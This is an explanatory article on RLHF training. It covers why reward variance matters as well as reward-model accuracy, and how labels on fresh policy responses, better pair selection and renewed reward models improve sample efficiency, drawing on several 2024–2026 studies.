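Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy is enough for best-of-n, which uses only the ranking, but PPO also depends on how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still produce almost no learning.

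Suppose a policy writes responses A and B about half the time each, and almost never writes C. A is better than B, and B is better than C. One reward model scores them 1, 0 and −1, and another scores them 1, 0.9 and −1. Both models rank the responses correctly, and both sets of scores run from −1 to 1. But the second model gives nearly the same score to the two responses the policy usually writes, so training with it only weakly favours A over B.

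The relevant quantity is the reward variance, which measures how much the scores of the policy's own responses differ:

$$V=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\Big].$$

In the example, $V$ is 0.25 for the first reward model and 0.0025 for the second. Razin and colleagues prove that raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes time at least of order $V^{-1/3}$. All else equal, this minimum is about 4.6 times as long with the second model. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the learned one. The extreme case is an uninformative GRPO group, in which every answer earns the same reward.

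They tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using a strong "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of stored UltraFeedback pairs and pairs generated by the policy, and made a sixth by compressing the gold scores without changing their order. The table shows the two extreme mixtures, the compressed version and the gold reward, all normalised to the same scale.

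| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses, per cent | Accuracy on stored responses, per cent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained on the policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Trained on stored pairs | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Squeezed gold reward | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

The squeezed reward never misranked a pair, but training on it improved the policy more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on one of the learned reward models raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward directly. With longer training, however, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could start to fall.

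After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the increase in gold reward, while accuracy averaged over both kinds of response correlated at −0.40. The second correlation is negative partly because the experiment included a perfectly accurate reward with deliberately low variance. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy still matters because variance alone can push the policy in the wrong direction. In a second experiment with public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's scores the most but didn't produce the best policy, because the model ranked responses poorly.

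This helps explain why more preference data can improve a reward model without improving the policy. Extra comparisons of old responses may raise the reward model's accuracy on old responses, as the second row of the table suggests, but leave it unable to distinguish between the responses the policy now writes. A PPO run may then appear to have reached its limit when it is still learning, but very slowly.

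### The right reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on which responses the policy generates, so the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with the same four public reward models, and the reward model that produced the largest increase in gold reward differed between policies.

Benchmarks that give each reward model a single score can't capture how far it limits online training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the best reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench went with worse results after online training.

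The newer benchmark by Malik and colleagues predicts best-of-n results much better. They used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model, on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on these tests.

The team ran PPO from the same SFT model with 17 reward models and measured each policy's average score on nine tests. The SFT model scored 54.1, and DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3. Very poor reward models gave poor policies, but among suitable ones, raising the reward model's benchmark score from 49.8 to 68.5 made little difference to the policy. Most of the PPO policies from suitable reward models were about as good as the DPO model. The best one was better than the DPO model, but this comparison favours PPO because the team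 chose the best checkpoint from several settings. With this model and dataset, PPO's advantage over DPO was small.

Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores did much worse in PPO. They were built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy came from Tülu 3. Both descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model, so even a different round of fine-tuning was enough to hurt results. Changing the KL penalty didn't help. Results also fell when the reward model was trained only on Skywork's preference data and PPO used prompts from Tülu's.

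The experiment doesn't show why a shared origin matters so much. One possible reason is low reward variance, since a reward model built on a different model may give similar scores to the responses this policy tends to produce. Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own reward model for PPO, using the data and training method of a high-scoring one but starting from a model in their policy's lineage, rather than downloading the finished reward model.

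## Whether labels on fresh responses change the rate of improvement

Online labelling provides new judgements on the policy's current responses, which PPO with a fixed reward model lacks. A 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind found that a policy trained with such labels can match one trained with ten times as many labels collected in advance, even when both methods use a reward model and reinforcement learning.

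### The same algorithm with old and new labels

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts covering writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. The model wrote responses to each prompt, and a simulated annotator compared two of them. The annotator was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human preferences. It converted its scores for the two responses into a Bradley–Terry probability and sampled the label from it, so the labels were noisy. The same annotator compared the trained policies with the SFT model on 1,000 new prompts.

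The baseline's name, "offline RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback), is misleading because the policy trains on its own new responses. All the labelled responses come from the SFT model, and a reward model learns from those labels. The reward model then scores the policy's new responses, and the policy is updated with a variant of REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm than PPO. The baseline combines online sampling with old labels, as ordinary PPO does, so any advantage over it must come from something other than using a reward model or reinforcement learning.

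The cleanest comparison is between the baseline and periodic RLHF. In periodic RLHF, the newest policy starts writing the responses to be labelled after every 25,600 comparisons, which gives about eight rounds with 200,000 labels. Each round, the reward model and policy restart from their initial weights and train on all the labels so far, just as in the baseline. The two methods use the same number of labels and the same training procedure, and differ only in which policy wrote the labelled responses. Periodic RLHF did much better, and the team report that shorter periods help more.

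The best method updated both models after every 64 labels and also chose which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the win rate the baseline reached with 200,000. The baseline's win rate kept rising with more labels, but much more slowly.

### Getting more from each label

The tenfold saving comes partly from fresh responses and partly from more policy training per label. The continuously updated methods generate 16 responses to each prompt and request one comparison. They update the reward model with the new labels, then train the policy on the compared pair and on the two responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards. They also train the policy on another batch of prompts, again choosing pairs by estimated reward. The baseline trains on one random pair per prompt.

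The update itself also differs. For a response $y$ paired with $y'$, the online methods multiply the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ by

$$p_\phi(y\succ y'\mid x)-\tfrac12+\epsilon,$$

where $p_\phi$ is the reward model's predicted preference and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant, which the team call an affirmative nudge. Each pair enters the update in both orders. If the reward model prefers one response with probability 0.7, the two signals without the nudge are 0.2 and −0.2. With an illustrative $\epsilon$ of 0.05, they become 0.25 and −0.15, so on balance the update slightly favours raising the probability of what the policy writes. Without the nudge, online training improved for a while and then collapsed. Keeping an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave a worse policy.

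The best method chooses which pairs to label by estimating where its reward model is uncertain. It adds 100 small networks, called heads, to the reward model, which increases the model's size by less than 5 per cent. Each head starts from different random weights and includes a random part that never changes, so heads trained on the same labels can still make different predictions about unfamiliar responses. From the 120 possible pairs of 16 responses, the method selects for labelling the pair whose predicted preference varies most between heads.

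A pair may not be worth labelling even when it is hard to tell which response is better. If all the heads predict a 50 per cent chance that the first response is better, the variance is zero, because they agree that the responses are equally good. If half predict 20 per cent and half 80 per cent, the variance is 0.09, and a label would help show which half is right. One prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

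In another test, the team removed the reward model and updated the policy directly with fresh labels. The best version they found did somewhat better than the baseline, but much worse than online training with a reward model. Fresh labels therefore helped even without a reward model, but helped most when used to train one, which could then score many more responses. The team didn't run DPO on the old labels for comparison, so we can't tell how far offline DPO would have fallen behind.

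### The thousandfold gain is an extrapolation

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method with 1 million labels would match the baseline with 1 billion. This is an extrapolation from runs with at most 200,000 labels. They fitted each method's win rate with

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

where $n$ is the number of labels and $a$ and $b$ take different values for each method. Setting the two win rates equal gives the number of labels that the baseline would need:

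$$n_{\text{old}}=a_{\text{old}}\left(\frac{n_{\text{new}}}{a_{\text{new}}}\right)^{b_{\text{new}}/b_{\text{old}}}.$$

If the two exponents were equal, fresh labels would always reduce the data needed by the same factor, much like the constant lead in the summarisation experiments. The projection requires a steeper curve for fresh labels. A fiftyfold increase in fresh labels, from 20,000 to 1 million, has to match a 5,000-fold increase in old ones, from 200,000 to 1 billion, so $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for the new method.

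Small errors in that ratio change the result substantially. If the ratio were 1.8, a million fresh labels would match about 230 million old ones instead of a billion. The formula also assumes that both methods approach a win rate of 100 per cent without a plateau. Unlike the tenfold saving, which was measured, the thousandfold saving depends on a curve continuing unchanged to 5,000 times the size of the largest baseline run.

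### How one round of labels improves the next

In theory, fresh labels should become more valuable as training goes on. Each round's policy covers the ideal policy better than the previous round's did, so the next labels are more informative. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

In their analysis, $r_k$ is the distance between the parameters of the policy after round $k$ and those of the ideal policy. $C(r)$ measures how badly a policy at distance $r$ can cover the ideal one. It equals 1 at distance zero and can be as large as $e^{2r}$. With the same number of new labels in each round, the error bound has the form

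$$r_{k+1}^2 = q\,C(r_k),$$

where $q$ is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels per round. Suppose $C(r)=e^{2r}$, the starting distance is 3 and $q$ is 0.0099. The bound then falls to 2.0 after one round, 0.74 after two, 0.21 after three and 0.12 after four. If the starting policy wrote all the responses instead, the same total number of labels would reduce it only to 1.0.

Now let $R$ be the largest possible starting distance, and $C$ the coverage cost at that distance. To bring the error down to $\varepsilon$, the number of labels needed is of order

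$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ with old responses},\qquad \max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right\}\ \text{ with new ones}.$$

The first restates the earlier worst-case limit for methods that learn only from the starting policy's responses. The second is enough for online DPO. The table gives both for $R=10$ and $C=1{,}000{,}000$. It omits constants, some logarithms and factors that depend on the number of features, so only the pattern is meaningful.

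| Target error | Labels on old responses | Labels on new responses | Ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 100 million | 4.6 million | 22 |
| 0.01 | 10 billion | 6.9 million | 1,400 |
| 0.001 | 1 trillion | 100 million | 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 100 trillion | 10 billion | 10,000 |

The advantage of fresh labels grows at first, then stays at $C/R^2$. Once the policy is close to ideal, better coverage adds little further improvement, and halving the error takes four times as many labels with either method. The theory therefore supports a large gap that widens at first, but not the permanently steeper curve that the thousandfold projection relies on.

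The result assumes that preferences follow Bradley–Terry and that the ideal policy is the reference policy reweighted by a weighted sum of known features. The ideal policy's responses must vary along every feature, and its coverage must not worsen too erratically with distance. The simplified rates also take $\beta$ to be about $1/R$. The labels must reflect the true preferences, and each round must begin with enough of them to overcome the starting policy's poor coverage. A real language model satisfies these conditions only roughly. The theorem is about DPO, so this advantage requires neither PPO nor a separate reward model.

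In a second theorem, half the responses come from a fixed distribution instead of the current policy. The developer designs this distribution before training so that its responses vary along all the features. Two rounds of labels are then enough, and the number needed no longer depends on $C$. Well-chosen fixed responses can therefore be very useful, but the design requires a separate calculation for every prompt.

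Kim and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on chat prompts, using labels from an existing reward model. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.0 per cent to 39.8, 43.2 and 45.4 over three rounds of online DPO. Three passes of DPO over fixed data reached 41.3. On Reddit summaries, DPO on the first round's data levelled off early and then got worse, while online DPO kept improving over five rounds. The online runs received new labels every round while the offline runs reused old ones, so these comparisons don't show what the same number of labels would have achieved on old responses.

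### Renewing the reward model

A reward model's accuracy can collapse as the policy changes, so it needs fresh labels. *D2PO* showed this in 2024 with small models, mostly on artificial tasks such as writing as many different nouns as possible. A reward model trained on 50,000 fixed comparisons became less accurate on most tasks as the policy trained against it, and at times was barely better than guessing. One that received new labels during training stayed useful, and on some tasks became more accurate.

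Training on a fixed set of comparisons also produced worse policies than collecting labels during training, even when the fixed set was much larger. With 50,000 fixed comparisons, DPO scored 12 on the noun task, PPO scored 24.9, and DPO on new responses ranked by the fixed reward model scored 33.2. Methods that collected labels during training reached higher rewards with 2,600 to 5,600 comparisons in total, including the initial 1,600. So training on new responses helped even without new labels, and adding new labels improved the policies further.

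The best results usually came from using labels on fresh responses to train a separate judge, which then ranked many more of the policy's responses for DPO. A reward model and a second DPO model worked about equally well as the judge. Using the policy as its own judge failed on two of the four artificial tasks. The evidence was weaker for ordinary chat, where updating the judge raised the reward it was meant to learn but didn't consistently improve AlpacaEval scores.

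Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran a more direct test with PPO in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy over four rounds, and in each round a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled 1,000 new comparisons. In the most useful version of the test, they trained a new reward model each round on only the latest 1,000 comparisons and restarted PPO from the SFT policy. The first and fourth rounds therefore used the same algorithm, starting policy and number of labels.

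The fourth round was clearly better than the first, mainly when the policy had moved far from its starting point. Beyond about 200 nats, the gold reward turned negative in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth. A developer who stops PPO early would gain less from the fourth round. Training on all 4,000 comparisons worked better still, especially between 50 and 200 nats, but it also used four times as much data.

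Even with fresh labels each round, improvements shrank after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained after four. Fresh labels also couldn't repair a policy that had already gone badly wrong. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold reward never rose above zero in the last two rounds. Restarting each round from the SFT policy was safer, but it discarded what the earlier policies had learned.

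### Which responses to compare

A comparison can be new and still teach very little. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, show that under Bradley–Terry the information in a pair is proportional to

$$p(1-p)\,gg^{\top},$$

where $p$ is the chance that the first response wins and $g$ is the difference between the gradients of the two rewards. The first part is largest when the responses are equally good. If one wins 95 per cent of the time, it is only about a fifth as large. The second part is close to zero when the responses are nearly identical. The most useful pairs are therefore similar in quality but different in ways that matter to the model.

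PILAF draws both responses from the current policy half the time. Otherwise, one comes from a version pushed further from the reference policy and the other from a version pulled back towards it. For each token, the two versions use the scores

$$(1+\beta)h_\theta-\beta h_{\text{ref}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1-\beta)h_\theta+\beta h_{\text{ref}},$$

where $h_\theta$ and $h_{\text{ref}}$ are the scores that the policy and the reference give each possible next token before these become probabilities. The label then tests whether the direction in which training has moved the policy is a good one. Sampling costs about 1.5 times as much as usual, but each pair still needs only one comparison.

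The team tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in the second round of DPO, with another reward model as the labeller. PILAF reached the other methods' final reward with about 40 per cent fewer training steps and labels. It ended with a reward of −9.80 and a divergence of 25 nats, compared with −10.16 and 35 nats for ordinary sampling. When the labels arrived at every step, the final rewards were almost equal, at −4.88 and −4.96, but PILAF's policy again diverged less. Choosing better pairs thus adds to the benefit of fresh labels, though the saving was much smaller than the tenfold saving at Google DeepMind.

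Choosing pairs badly can waste almost all the labels. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, study methods that favour responses whose rewards are uncertain but might be high. In their example, response A has a reward of 1, and B and C have rewards of 0. The method measures uncertainty relative to A, and it keeps generating B and C because their rewards relative to A are uncertain. But it compares them with each other, which doesn't reduce that uncertainty. If rewards can range up to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, there is at least a 16 per cent chance that the policy stays far from the best one for about 11,000 comparisons. Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and prove that this avoids the exponential delay for a single prompt with a limited set of responses.

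Sampling from the current policy without deliberate exploration may take a very long time to produce a rare but excellent response. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a bonus for response pairs unlike those already compared. It represents each pair by a vector $\psi$, the difference between the network's internal representations of the two responses. The bonus is proportional to $\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi}$, where $V$ adds up past comparisons in each direction. In the simplest case, 99 earlier comparisons along one direction reduce its bonus to a tenth of its initial value. The method beat other exploration methods on several benchmarks. These results are consistent with the coverage theorem, which also requires a large first batch when good responses are rare.

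### Simulated annotators

Reward models, language models or simple programs supplied the labels in all of these experiments, so we don't know how large the saving would be with human annotators. The DeepMind simulator follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, which the trained reward model also assumes. Human annotators don't follow it exactly, and they may be least reliable on close comparisons, which PILAF tends to favour.

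A more serious problem is that the simulator both supplied the labels and scored the results. It was trained on human judgements of earlier models' responses, and may be wrong about the new kinds of response that training produces. A method that keeps querying it about such responses can learn its errors faster than the baseline, which would raise the method's win rate. Human raters might reject those responses, and their fresh labels would then correct the policy. Human labels could therefore make the measured advantage smaller or larger.

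Speed is another difficulty. Updating after every 64 labels means more than 300 updates for 20,000 labels. A simulator can supply each batch immediately, but with human annotators, training would have to wait or continue on slightly old labels. Periodic collection is easier to organise, and Anthropic used it with human annotators in 2022, retraining its models on feedback about their latest versions. For a developer who pays people to label responses, the comparison between periodic and offline RLHF is therefore the most relevant part of the DeepMind study, even though it shows a smaller reduction in labels than the headline figure.
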